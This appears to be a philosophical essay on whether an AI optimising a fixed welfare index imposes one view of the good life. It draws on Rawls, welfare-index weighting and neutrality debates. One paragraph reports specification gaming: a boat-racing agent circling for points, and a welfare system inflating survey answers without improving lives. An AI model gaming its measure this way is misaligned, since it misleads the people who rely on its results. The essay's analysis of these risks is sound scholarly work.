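# Whether an AI optimising a fixed measure of human welfare imposes one conception of the good

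## What a fixed measure of welfare is, and what a conception of the good is

A welfare measure is a rule that turns facts about people's lives into a score for how well those lives are going. Economists and international agencies have built many, mostly to compare countries or to follow one country over time. An AI system could take such a score as its goal and choose whatever actions raise it. But people disagree about what makes a life go well, so the system would be acting on an answer that some of the people it affects reject. It is reasonable to ask whether this imposes one view of the good life on all of them.

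A monk owns almost nothing, eats little and spends most of the day in silent prayer. An entrepreneur has started three companies, sleeps five hours a night, sees less of her children than she would like, and would do it all again. Neither would swap lives with the other. Anyone who wants to measure both lives on one scale has to decide how much an hour of silence is worth against an hour of building something. The monk and the entrepreneur would give different answers, which is largely why they live differently.

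### Conceptions of the good

The two differ in their conception of the good, which is a person's or community's view of what makes a life worth living and which aims matter most. The American political philosopher John Rawls, who objected to ordering a society around any single standard of the good, did much to popularise the term. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 1985) describes a conception of the good as normally including a scheme of final ends, meaning things a person wants for their own sake. It also includes attachments to other people and loyalties to groups, so the entrepreneur counts her family and staff doing well as part of her own good. These ends and attachments rest on a religious, philosophical or moral view of one's relation to the world, which explains why they matter.

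*Conception of the good* (Mandle and Reidy, 2014) quotes Rawls's later and shorter definition, which begins with "an ordered family of final ends and aims". The order matters because the monk and the entrepreneur could list the same good things, rank them differently, and so lead the different lives they do. The monk doesn't despise health, and the entrepreneur may well enjoy a quiet hour.

Rawls also thinks of people as able to revise their conception of the good, and they do, as when an entrepreneur enters a monastery. A measure fixed in advance does not change when people make such revisions.

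### The three choices inside a measure

A fixed welfare measure is a rule, set in advance, that turns facts about people's lives into one score. Whoever writes the rule has to choose the dimensions (which parts of life count), the weights (how much each part counts) and a way of combining the parts.

The Joint Research Centre's *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a policy brief from the European Commission's science service, gives a simple example. Person A earns 50,000 euros and has a health score of 70 out of 100. Person B earns 40,000 euros and has perfect health. If income is scored on a scale from 0 to 100,000 euros and the two dimensions get equal weight, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.7, so B counts as better off. If income gets more than three-quarters of the weight, A does. The equal-weights version also implies a price for health of 1,000 euros a point.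 That price depends on the income scale's upper limit, though nobody chose the limit to set it.

The same thing happens, more awkwardly, with the monk and the entrepreneur. Suppose material comfort and peace of mind are each scored from 0 to 1. In this invented example, the monk scores 0.1 on comfort and 0.9 on peace of mind. The entrepreneur, whose money is mostly tied up in the business, scores 0.6 on comfort and 0.3 on peace of mind.

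| Measure | Monk | Entrepreneur |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort and peace of mind, equal weights, plain average | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same, with accomplishment as a third dimension (monk 0.2, entrepreneur 0.9) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Comfort and peace of mind, 60% of the weight on comfort, plain average | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Comfort and peace of mind, equal weights, geometric mean (multiply the two scores, take the square root) | 0.30 | 0.42 |

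The monk ranks higher in the top row and lower in all the others. The facts about both lives are the same in every row, except that one row also takes accomplishment into account. Each of the three choices is enough on its own to reverse the ranking.

Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, write a large class of such measures as one formula:

$$I(x) = \left(w_1 I_1(x_1)^{\beta} + \dots + w_m I_m(x_m)^{\beta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

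Here $x_1$ to $x_m$ are a person's achievements in each of $m$ dimensions, the functions $I_1$ to $I_m$ put them on a common scale, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_m$ are zero or more and add up to one. The number $\beta$ determines how far a gain in one dimension can make up for a loss in another. At $\beta = 1$ the formula is a weighted average, so a large enough gain in any dimension can cancel a loss in any other. The case $\beta = 0$ is defined separately, as a geometric mean. As $\beta$ falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches that of the person's worst dimension, which for the monk would be 0.1.

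Choosing a value for $\beta$ means taking a view about how to live. A low value favours balanced lives over lopsided ones, and the monk's life is lopsided on purpose. The weights are also never negative, and the usual scales run upwards, so more income can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. The monk, who took a vow of poverty, sees his poverty as part of what makes his life good rather than as a shortfall that prayer makes up for, and a measure of this kind has no way to record that.

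The best-known fixed measure in use is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for most countries. The UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how the index combines scores for three dimensions, which are a long and healthy life, knowledge, and a decent standard of living. Each is scored between a minimum and a maximum, which for life expectancy are 20 and 85 years. Income enters as a logarithm, so each extra dollar counts for less than the one before, and income above 75,000 dollars a head doesn't count. In 2023 Benin scored 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean of those scores is 0.515, whereas a plain average would have been 0.525.

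UNDP used to take a plain average. It switched so that an improvement would count for more where a country has less, as the NYU Development Research Institute's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* explains. That seems sensible for countries, which rarely choose to have low incomes. But it was still a choice, and the earlier version had odd consequences too. Decancq and Lugo calculated that, under that version, an extra year of life expectancy was worth nearly 7,000 dollars of income per head in Belgium and about 300 in Côte d'Ivoire. It's hard to believe that anyone who saw those values would have agreed to them.

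In Decancq and Lugo's view, neither weighting everything equally nor letting the data set the weights avoids these problems. Equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and every dimension left off the list gets a weight of zero. Statistical methods can find patterns in how people live, but those patterns don't settle how much health ought to count against income. So the weights have to come from somebody's values, and some people's lives will be scored by values they don't share.

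The choice of weights matters more in some cases than in others. If one person is healthier, richer and calmer than another, any set of weights puts that person ahead, if everyone agrees that health, money and calm are good. Decancq and Lugo describe methods that accept a range of weights and rank a pair only when all the weights in the range agree on the order. These methods leave many pairs unranked, surely including the monk and the entrepreneur. Such pairs are not rare. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 study of 329 American metropolitan areas, in which Becker and colleagues found that 134 could come first for quality of life, depending only on the weights, and 59 could come either first or last.

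### What the score is supposed to track

Dimensions and weights are meant to capture what philosophers call well-being, which is what is good for a person in itself. Money is the standard example of something that doesn't qualify, because wealth is valuable only as a means, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). Well-being is also narrower than a conception of the good. The monk may think that serving God matters more than how his own life goes for him, and a welfare measure would then miss what he cares about most, however well it tracked his welfare.

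Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted accounts of well-being into three families. On the hedonist account, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration, so pleasures could in principle be added up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests this with a choice between eighty years of a rich human life and the faintly pleasant life of a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as you like. By Bentham's measure, a long enough oyster life is better, yet many people say they would never choose it. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are better in kind than others, though it is not clear that this is still hedonism. A simple hedonist would compare the monk and the entrepreneur by how each feels from day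 to day, and would count the monk's devotion only for its effect on his mood.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Robert Nozick's experience machine is one reason people move to this view. The machine could give the entrepreneur every sensation of building a company, but she wants to actually build one, and on the machine she wouldn't. Economists had the more practical reason that choices are easier to observe than pleasure. Desire theorists differ over which desires count. Some count whatever a person wants now. Others count wants about the shape of a whole life, in the spirit of Parfit's phrase "what, throughout his life, would best fulfil his desires", quoted in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*. Still others count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. To turn desires into a score, economists often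 use equivalent income. Suppose the Joint Research Centre's person A, who has 50,000 euros and a health score of 70, would give up 1,000 euros for each extra point of health. A would then be equally well off, by A's own preferences, with 20,000 euros and perfect health, so A's score is 20,000.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples. If friendship is one of these goods, a hermit who has trained himself to want no friends and is perfectly cheerful without them is still missing something good. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. List theorists disagree about what, if anything, the entries have in common and about how to find out what belongs on the list. According to the Stanford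 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ultimately have to rely on reflective judgement, as does everyone else in this debate.

A capability is a person's real freedom to achieve a functioning, which is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. A monk who turned down a career and a labourer who never had the chance of one may have the same income but very different capabilities.

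### Acting on the score

Someone can firmly hold one of these accounts of which lives go best and still think that nobody should interfere with how other people live. A system that optimises the score will interfere whenever doing so raises the score, unless its designers build in limits.

To optimise an objective is to choose the available action with the highest predicted score. For example, a system might advise a regional government on whether to spend a building grant on a retreat house or a business park. For each project, it predicts how comfortable and how calm every resident will be, applies the weights and the combining rule, and adds up the results. (Adding up across people also needs a rule, but that rule concerns fairness between people more than the good life.) It then recommends the project with the higher total, even if the margin is tiny. The procedure does not include a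 review of the weights. Developers of modern AI seldom program this kind of search by hand. They may instead train the system, repeatedly adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, but the score still determines what the training favours.

The developers of today's leading models do not train them to raise a welfare measure, but *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes building one into AI objectives.

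Most worries about giving an AI system a numerical goal are separate from the question of imposition. One is that the system will game its measure. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It went in circles, collecting a high score, and never finished the race. A welfare system might similarly get people to report higher life satisfaction on a survey without improving their lives. Another worry is that training might produce a system that pursues some other goal and raises welfare only while doing so serves that goal. Both problems are serious, but to examine imposition we have to set them aside and assume a system that optimises the measure as intended, with accurate data and no gaming.

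The monk can still object to that system. When the boat goes in circles, everyone watching can see that something has gone wrong, and the people who wrote the scoring rule can try to write a better one. Suppose instead that the grant goes to the business park, and that the residents' comfort rises and their peace of mind falls by as much as the system predicted. The designers will say that the system worked. The monk may accept all their figures and still deny that the valley is better off, because he disagrees with how the system weighs comfort against peace of mind.

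## Rawls's objection to maximising a single standard of the good

The monk's complaint about the valley resembles one that Rawls made about utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right policy is the one that produces the most happiness or satisfaction. Utilitarians first say what is good and then define the right action as the one that produces the most of it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), Rawls calls theories with this structure teleological. A system that optimises a welfare score has the same structure, because its designers first choose the score and the right action is then whichever one raises it most.

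Rawls thinks that even if we could compare people's happiness perfectly, we would still have to ask whether happiness is the thing to maximise. Critics of utilitarianism often complain that such comparisons are impossible, but for Rawls "the real objection to utilitarianism lies elsewhere". He gives four arguments, three in the book and one in a later essay. They start from different premises, so a welfare measure can avoid one and still be open to another.

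### The original position and primary goods

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who in it they would be. He calls this imagined situation the original position and the people in it the parties. The parties choose behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing general facts about economics, politics and psychology but not their own class, talents or conception of the good. None of them can tell whether they will turn out to be the monk or the entrepreneur, so none can hold out for principles that suit them. Anyone can enter the original position at any time by reasoning within these limits. Since the limits leave everyone with the same information, Rawls expects everyone to reach the same answer.

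Rawls argues that people who don't know what they want can still tell which principles are better for them by looking at primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. In the first edition of A Theory of Justice, he described these as things that rational people want whatever else they want. He later found that description ambiguous, and in the revised edition primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a whole life. A monk may discover, once the veil of ignorance lifts, that he has no use for more income. Rawls allows for people who turn down a larger share for religious reasons, and points out that nobody has to accept one.

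According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thinks the most rational choice for the parties would be two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic rights and liberties, and the second secures fair equality of opportunity and a guaranteed minimum of income and other all-purpose means. In Rawls's wording, economic inequalities must most benefit the people who have least, which he calls the difference principle. The liberties come first, so society may not trade them for a richer economy.

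Rawls also uses primary goods to judge who is better off. He compares people's shares of these goods without considering how much satisfaction they get from them or whether their aims are worth pursuing. Some critics doubt that this is as neutral as it seems. The economist Amartya Sen objects that people differ in what they can do with the same share.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

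To maximise total welfare, someone has to put everyone's welfare on one scale. Economists can partly do this by observing how people choose between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices are consistent enough, we can assign a number $U$ to each outcome so that the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of $U$. But the zero and the unit are arbitrary, because if $U$ fits the monk's choices, so does $aU + b$ for any positive $a$. Adding the monk's numbers to the entrepreneur's is therefore as meaningless as adding a Celsius reading to a Fahrenheit one.

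The zero-one rule is a familiar way to fix this. It gives each person's worst possible situation a score of 0 and their best a score of 1:

$$u_i(x) = \frac{U_i(x) - U_i(\text{worst})}{U_i(\text{best}) - U_i(\text{worst})}$$

The arbitrary $a$ and $b$ cancel out, and everyone's scale has the same length, which looks like a way of counting each person equally.

Now suppose that the monk needs 20,000 euros to have everything he hopes for, which is a mended roof and a wall against the traffic noise. The entrepreneur needs 100,000 to open in a second country. Suppose each starts from their worst situation, with a score of 0, and their score rises in proportion to the money. Then 10,000 euros adds 0.5 to the monk's score and 0.1 to hers. A government that maximises the total will give the first 20,000 euros to the monk. With 40,000, it can bring him to 1 and her to 0.2, for a total of 1.2. But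 if it first persuades her to want only a mended roof and some quiet, the same 40,000 euros produces a total of 2.

Rawls concludes that, under the zero-one rule, people who are easily satisfied generally have the stronger claims and that, other things equal, society does better by educating people to have simple desires. Few people who found the rule fair at first probably expected these consequences.

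Other rules look just as fair. Rawls mentions one that sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and makes their scores for all the outcomes add up to 1, so that everyone has the same average score rather than the same maximum. The table applies both rules to an invented choice between three building projects.

| Project | Zero-one rule: monk + entrepreneur | Total | Scores add up to 1: monk + entrepreneur | Total |
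|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat house | 1 + 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 + 0 | 0.91 |
| Business park | 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0 + 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conference centre with a small chapel | 0.1 + 1 | 1.10 | 0.09 + 0.50 | 0.59 |

The conference centre wins under the zero-one rule, and the retreat house wins under the second rule. The entrepreneur would be happy with either of two projects, so the second rule splits her unit between them, but it gives nearly all of the monk's unit to the one project he cares about. It's hard to see what fact about the two people could determine which rule is correct.

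Rawls finds the same problem in other methods. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest differences in satisfaction that a person can notice, and treating each step as equal for everyone. This gives more weight to people who notice finer differences, and people can be trained to notice them. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities depend partly on a person's attitude to risk, so a cautious person and a bold one with otherwise similar tastes will get different scores.

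The argument has two premises. The first is that maximising total welfare requires some method of comparing people's welfare. The second is that several methods are available which lead to different decisions, and the ordinary idea of well-being doesn't settle which one to use. It follows that whoever picks the method makes a moral choice. Rawls goes further and says that we had best abandon measuring and summing well-being altogether. The argument alone doesn't establish this, because a utilitarian can admit that the zero-one rule is a moral choice and then defend it as one, or defend a better rule.

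Rawls also has a smaller version of this problem, because someone has to decide how much income counts against, say, the powers that go with a job. He admits to relying on "intuitive estimates" for this, but he needs far fewer of them because he only has to find out who is worst off and what would help them, without adding one person's gains to another's.

### What people would authorise

Rawls's second argument is against perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are objectively better and that institutions may promote them. In its strict form, society should maximise human excellence in art, science and culture. Rawls argues that the parties in the original position would not agree to this. They share no standard of excellence, and they know that they may have religious or moral commitments they can't put at risk, though they don't know which ones. Even if they adopted a standard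 clear enough to maximise, it would require restricting someone's worship whenever that raised the total, and any of them might be the person restricted. So they insist on equal liberty. As Rawls puts it, "They cannot risk their freedom by authorizing a standard of value" for society to maximise.

Rawls's objection also applies to standards that aren't about excellence. He says the parties have no more reason to agree to maximise pleasure than to maximise any other particular objective. Someone behind the veil of ignorance who agreed to a score that weighs comfort against peace of mind would be betting on which of the two they will turn out to care about.

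Rawls is not a sceptic about value. He thinks one person's work is often unquestionably better than another's, and he says that people's activities differ vastly in worth. In his view, opera lovers may found opera companies, and citizens may agree to tax themselves to pay for opera, but the state may not make other people pay on the ground that opera is intrinsically valuable. So a proof that the monk's life is finer than the entrepreneur's would not affect his argument.

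In *Rawls' Theory of Justice* (1973), the philosopher Scanlon asks why the parties, who may draw on any knowledge of economics, shouldn't also know which pursuits are better, if some really are. He answers on Rawls's behalf that institutions are just only if we can defend them to each member by what they do for that person's good, as that person sees it. The parties therefore defer to the judgement they will later make as real citizens, even though it may be mistaken. Scanlon admits that this doesn't refute perfectionism, since it describes a rival ideal, "co-operation on a footing of justice", that a convinced perfectionist can reject. He suggests asking whether Rawls's picture of people as choosers of their own ends is more controversial than the conclusions Rawls draws from it, and he doubts that it is.

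Utilitarians can also question why the parties would settle for a measure of means, since rights and income matter to people because of the lives they make possible. In *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, the philosopher Richard Arneson finds Rawls's case for tracking primary goods instead of utility unconvincing. He also rejects the absolute priority of the basic liberties, because it ignores how much a given liberty contributes to the quality of anyone's life. Parties who wanted their lives to go well might reasonably give up a little liberty if doing so would make every life much better.

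Rawls anticipated this objection, and part of his reply is about responsibility. In *Social unity and primary goods*, published in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he imagines two people on the same income. One is happy on a plain diet of bread, beans and milk. The other is miserable without fine wine and unusual food. If we compare satisfaction, the second is worse off and seems to have a claim to more. Rawls replies that people have some part in forming their own tastes, and that the person with simple tastes shouldn't get less so that the other can afford expensive ones. This argument is persuasive about wine but much less so about illness, and Rawls sets special medical needs aside as a problem for later.

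Arneson argues that even if the case for primary goods fails, it does not follow that we should maximise utility alone. The classical utilitarian sum of everyone's utility is one of many functions that morality might tell us to maximise. He prefers one that gives extra weight, though not absolute priority, to gains for people who are worse off. This is still a form of maximising, but it leaves the designers of a welfare score with most of their original choices to make, and it lacks Rawls's guarantee that the monk's liberty cannot be traded for other gains.

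The authorisation argument also weakens if the maximising happens inside firm limits. Rawls discusses "mixed conceptions", in which society secures equal basic liberties first and maximises average welfare only within them, and he admits that they are much harder to argue against. Under such a conception, the monk keeps his freedom to worship and can lose only the building grant. Rawls's main complaint about mixed conceptions is that they are vague. Estimates of welfare are so rough that people can defend opposite policies with equal confidence, and the powerful can exploit this. A fixed welfare measure doesn't have that fault, because anyone can read its weights. Rawls therefore has to rely mostly on his other arguments against a system that maximises a precise score and can never touch the basic liberties.

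### One aim above all the others

People might not mind authorising a standard if it captured something that everyone's aims come down to. Rawls calls this a dominant end, an aim that takes absolute precedence over the rest. He sees its attraction, and illustrates it with a holiday on which we can go to Rome or Paris but not both, and would like to see the great church in one and the great museum in the other. If thinking harder about why we want to go doesn't settle it, we just have to choose. With a dominant end we would never be stuck like this, because every choice would be a calculation about means.

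Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, did have a dominant end, which was to serve God and thereby save his soul. He held that we should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only so far as that end requires. Rawls thinks this view is extreme, and that it seems less so only because God's intentions are partly obscure. When the end is something definite, such as wealth or political power, the fanaticism is obvious. Rawls writes that "human good is heterogeneous because the aims of the self are heterogeneous", and that a person who subordinates all those aims to one disfigures the self for the sake of system.

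Hedonists hope to avoid the fanaticism by choosing pleasant feeling as the end. We can find pleasure in almost anything, so maximising it doesn't seem to commit anyone to a particular way of life. Rawls has two replies. First, if pleasure is definite enough to measure, it is only one kind of feeling among the many things people care about, and putting it above everything else is as unbalanced as doing the same with money. Second, pleasures conflict with one another. Aristotle thought that a good man would prefer one noble year to many humdrum ones, while Petrarch said that a thousand pleasures were not worth one pain. Neither could have reached his view by measuring pleasure, so hedonism doesn't solve the original problem of choosing between Rome and Paris.

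Rawls then extends the argument from one person to many. A utilitarian needs a common measure to add up different people's good, and pleasant feeling seems to be one. Rawls therefore expects teleological theories to tend towards hedonism when their defenders try to make them precise, though he doesn't claim they must.

Rawls's objection is harder to apply to an index with several dimensions. Its designers can say that they value health, knowledge and friendship each for its own sake, and that the score only records how the three balance. Rawls allows for what he calls an inclusive end, a plan of life that puts many aims in order without reducing them to one. But he means a plan that a person makes for their own life and can change, whereas the index puts the same aims in the same order for everybody.

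Rawls's argument is also awkward to use on the monk's behalf, because the monk may well be a follower of Loyola who subordinates all his aims to one end. Rawls says that doing this "strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad", which is itself a harsh judgement on a conception of the good. A government that acted on that judgement would treat the monk roughly as the argument accuses the hedonist of treating everyone else.

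### A preference that everyone shares

Many economists would say they gave up looking for a common sensation long ago. They use a utility function only to record what a person prefers, and Rawls agrees that such a record doesn't commit the person to any dominant end. But without a common scale, we can't add up different people's records or even compare who is better off. Rawls's fourth argument is about what it would take to put them on one.

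Rawls's 1982 essay borrows its set-up from two economists, Kenneth Arrow and Serge-Christophe Kolm. Write a person's level of well-being as

$$w = u(x, y)$$

where $x$ covers the person's circumstances, such as income, rights and opportunities, and $y$ covers the person's own features, such as talents, desires, final ends and traits of character. If the monk and the entrepreneur rank lives differently, something about them must explain it, perhaps temperament or faith. Kolm's move is to take whatever explains the difference and make it part of what they are ranking. We stop asking them whether a monastery is better than a company. We ask whether it is better to live in a monastery with a monk's faith and temperament or to run a company with an entrepreneur's. Once everything that made them disagree has gone into $y$, they should give the same answer, and so should everyone else. Rawls calls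 the result a shared highest-order preference.

If the members of a society accept $u$ as their public standard, they must all agree with its rankings. If $u$ ranks the entrepreneur's total situation above the monk's, the monk must agree that it would be better to be her, with her ambitions and without his God. And since he can partly change $y$, he has reason to start changing it. Rawls calls people who think like this "bare persons". They are ready to drop any conviction, attachment or loyalty when another would bring a higher score. Sen and Williams make a related complaint in their introduction to the collection, where they write that utilitarians treat people as the places where utility occurs, so that individuals count for no more than single petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

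Rawls's contrasting case is a society with two groups. One values gentleness and the contemplation of nature, and the other enjoys risk, rivalry and winning. Each finds the other's way of life distasteful. He thinks that there is no common basis on which members of both groups could rank their total situations, and that what can hold them together is agreement about what is just. The function he uses to compare them is

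$$g = f(x_i, \bar{p})$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s share of primary goods and $\bar{p}$ stands for the features of free and equal citizens, which are the same for everyone. The monk's faith and the entrepreneur's ambition don't appear in it at all.

Rawls claims less for this argument than his readers sometimes do. His direct target is a version of utilitarianism that compares people's levels of well-being but not the sizes of their gains and losses. He believes that much the same applies to classical utilitarianism, but he works that case out in less detail. Arrow, who supplied the formula, did not accept the doctrine and worried that reducing a person to a list of qualities was "denying his individuality in a deep sense". Rawls traces what a society would be like if its members shared such a scale, and he says that he hasn't shown utilitarianism to be false or incoherent.

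A utilitarian can reply that people needn't share the ranking. A hospital may use a common score to decide who gets a bed, and the monk can accept its decision without wishing he were the patient in the next ward. That seems right, and it suggests that the argument is weaker against narrow uses of a score. The reply runs into a problem when a score is meant to cover people's whole lives. If everyone shares the ranking, they are bare persons. If they don't, officials or designers are ranking the monk's whole life, including his faith, on a scale he has reason to reject. A developer who writes a welfare measure for a large population will almost certainly be ranking people's lives on a scale that some of them have reason to reject.

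### Reasonable pluralism

Rawls came to think that *A Theory of Justice* had assumed too much agreement. Its ideal society was stable partly because citizens all accepted the same moral philosophy, and he no longer expected such agreement in a free society. *Political Liberalism* (1993) starts from what he calls reasonable pluralism, the lasting disagreement about the good life among reasonable people who live under free institutions. They disagree because evidence about how to live is complicated, people who agree on what matters still weigh it differently, and their experiences affect how they judge. The disagreement needn't come from stupidity or selfishness. Many people hold a comprehensive doctrine, which is a religious, moral or philosophical view covering much or all of life, and Rawls thinks that a state could keep everyone united behind one such doctrine only by oppression. His examples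 include medieval Catholicism and utilitarianism.

According to Estlund (1996), in *The Survival of Egalitarian Justice in John Rawls's Political Liberalism*, *A Theory of Justice* is mainly about justice, while *Political Liberalism* is mainly about legitimacy, or roughly when it is permissible to use coercive public power. Rawls holds that citizens may use such power over one another only under a constitution whose essentials they can all, as free and equal, reasonably be expected to endorse.

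The objection now starts from the claim that reasonable people will always disagree about what makes life worth living. A government that organises society's basic institutions to maximise one account of the good uses everyone's power on behalf of a doctrine that some reasonable citizens reject, so it acts illegitimately even if the account is true. The objection no longer depends on showing that the measure is arbitrary or that a life with one dominant end is mad. The monk can put God above everything else and still count as a reasonable citizen, provided that he doesn't ask the state to make others do the same. A utilitarian can be a reasonable citizen on the same terms, and Rawls hopes that many utilitarians will support liberal institutions because these come close enough to what their own theory recommends.

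In *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, Arneson maintains that the ideal of legitimacy does not change his conclusions about maximising. Freiman (2013), in *Utilitarianism and Public Justification*, argues that liberals in this tradition, who regularly base their case on the supposed defects of utilitarianism, misinterpret the implications of their own theory. Rawls's objection depends largely on the premise that power needs a justification every reasonable citizen can accept. Someone who thinks a welfare-maximising policy would spare thousands of people a miserable life may ask why a reasonable minority's disagreement should be enough to stop it. Rawls can answer that people who would override the minority aren't offering it fair terms of cooperation, and so aren't reasonable in his sense. A critic will say that he has built his conclusion into his definition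 of "reasonable". Scanlon's verdict on the earlier book seems to apply here too: Rawls has described an attractive ideal of how citizens should treat one another, but people who don't share it can decline it without contradicting themselves.

Both books also limit the scope of the objection. Rawls wrote his principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, economic and social institutions, because these affect people so deeply and from birth. In his 1982 essay, he says that primary goods are the wrong basis for many other comparisons. Doctors should consider what their patients need, and people choosing birthday presents should consider what their friends would like. *Political Liberalism* likewise applies its strictest demands to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and leaves most other legislation, including funding for museums and parks, to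 ordinary politics. So a system that recommends where to spend one building grant is probably doing nothing that Rawls would call illegitimate, even if the monk loses. A system that used the same score to set the valley's taxes, run its schools and decide who may build what, year after year, would be much closer to what he objected to.

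## When favouring a way of life amounts to imposing it

Suppose the valley hands its taxes, schools and planning to the system, and comfort makes up 60 per cent of the measure. The monastery could then fare badly in four ways. The system might rank the monks' way of life below the entrepreneur's and do nothing more. It might give the monastery less money or land than it gives other uses. It might make monastic life harder, for instance by sending traffic past the chapel. Or it might forbid monastic life. Most people would call the ban an imposition but be less sure about the other three.

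Some bans are justified. Rawls accepts that a just society will forbid ways of life that depend on repressing other people, such as slavery. The reason for banning slavery is what slaveholders do to others. The monks repress nobody, so the reason for banning the monastery would presumably be a low opinion of how they live.

A low score in a file that nobody reads leaves the monks as free as they were. A public score might be different, because it could show disrespect for them. But the philosopher Joseph Raz points out that people can revise their views, which suggests that a state could respect them as reasoning beings without respecting every view they hold. Defenders of neutrality can answer with Martha Nussbaum's argument, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, that people's doctrines are so deeply a part of their search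 for meaning that a government which denigrates those doctrines suggests that the people are "less worthy than other citizens". The score matters more once someone acts on it. Until then the monks can carry on as before, so even if Nussbaum is right, the wrong she describes is closer to an insult than to an imposition.

It is harder to judge when funding imposes a way of life. The philosopher Gerald Gaus holds that political power is unavoidably coercive and so always needs a moral justification. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* answers that a moderate perfectionist state coerces people only indirectly, in a way it can justify. Whoever is right, a grant isn't an imposition merely because it is small. Rawls points out that some believers feel bound to build magnificent cathedrals while others need very little, and that a state which tried to fund every faith according to its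 needs would set citizens against one another. If all the residents get the same grant and the monks can't afford a bell tower with theirs, nobody has imposed anything on them. It is different if the system cuts their grant because a life like theirs scores 0.42 and a life like the entrepreneur's scores 0.48, since the monks are then paying taxes into a fund that puts them at a disadvantage because of a judgement they reject.

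### Neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect

Nearly every policy makes some way of life harder, but it would be odd to call every policy an imposition. Rawls handles this by distinguishing two kinds of neutrality. Institutions are neutral in aim if they are not intended to favour any conception of the good, and neutral in effect if they don't make any conception easier or harder to live by. Suppose a council builds a road near a monastery so that ambulances reach the hospital ten minutes sooner. The road is neutral in aim but not in effect, because the traffic spoils the monastery's silence and the monastery now attracts one novice a year instead of two.

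Rawls claims only neutrality of aim for his principles, because he thinks neutrality of effect is impracticable. Any set of basic institutions will encourage some ways of life and discourage others. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state and persecuting its rivals will die out in a free society. If schools teach children that leaving their faith is not a crime, some may leave it. Rawls agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that every society excludes some ways of life that have real value, and he admits that "neutral" may be a misleading word for a society like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* record that defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, and that Steven Wall argued in 2001 that they do this too quickly.

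An ordinary council also has the excuse that it can't foresee most of what its road will do. A powerful optimiser could predict the loss of novices, compare two hundred routes, and find one that saves nine minutes and leaves the chapel quiet. If a council had this information and still chose the route that saves ten minutes, it would be deciding that the extra minute matters more than the harm to the monastery.

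But even with better prediction, a system can't accommodate every way of life. The school still has to tell the children about their rights or not tell them. It is also unclear what a neutral effect would be. If the monastery attracted two novices a year partly because the valley had no jobs, a system that keeps the number at two is preserving an effect of poverty. So Rawls seems to be right that complete neutrality of effect can't be achieved, even by a very capable system. But the people who run the system can no longer excuse an avoidable effect by saying that nobody foresaw it.

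Neutrality of aim is harder for a welfare optimiser to satisfy. The ambulance road would be worth building even if it left the monastery unaffected. But a school programme that steers children towards business careers raises the score by drawing them away from the monastery, because each child who grows up to live like the entrepreneur instead of the monk adds 0.06 to the total on the comfort-heavy measure.

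The designers might defend the programme on neutral grounds, for example that comfortable people cost the health service less. Many philosophers test a policy by its public justification, partly because officials can conceal their aims. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Patten (2012) and Kramer (2017) argue that a neutral justification isn't enough. A state that promotes one religion for the sake of civil peace has a neutral reason, but it still takes sides between religions.

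### Three senses of elitism

The monks might also call the system elitist. They could mean that it treats some lives as better than others, that it treats some people as better judges of lives, or that it gives more to people who live better. Someone can accept one of these ideas and reject the other two.

The legal theorist Bruce Ackerman separates two claims in a definition of neutrality quoted in The New York Review of Books. He bars people in power from justifying what they do by saying either that their conception of the good is better than a fellow citizen's or that they are "intrinsically superior" to a fellow citizen. These claims are different, since a monk can think that prayer is the best way to spend a life and also think that he is a worse man than most.

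Almost everyone believes that some lives are better than others. A mother who hopes her son will stop gambling believes it, and every welfare measure implies it. The charge of elitism in this sense is therefore true of every measure, but it is a weak objection on its own.

The charge about judges is more serious. The designers who set the weight on comfort at 60 per cent needn't think they are wiser than the monks, and may have picked the number only to meet a deadline. But once the system runs on that number, it decides what happens in the valley according to the designers' opinion about comfort rather than the monks'.

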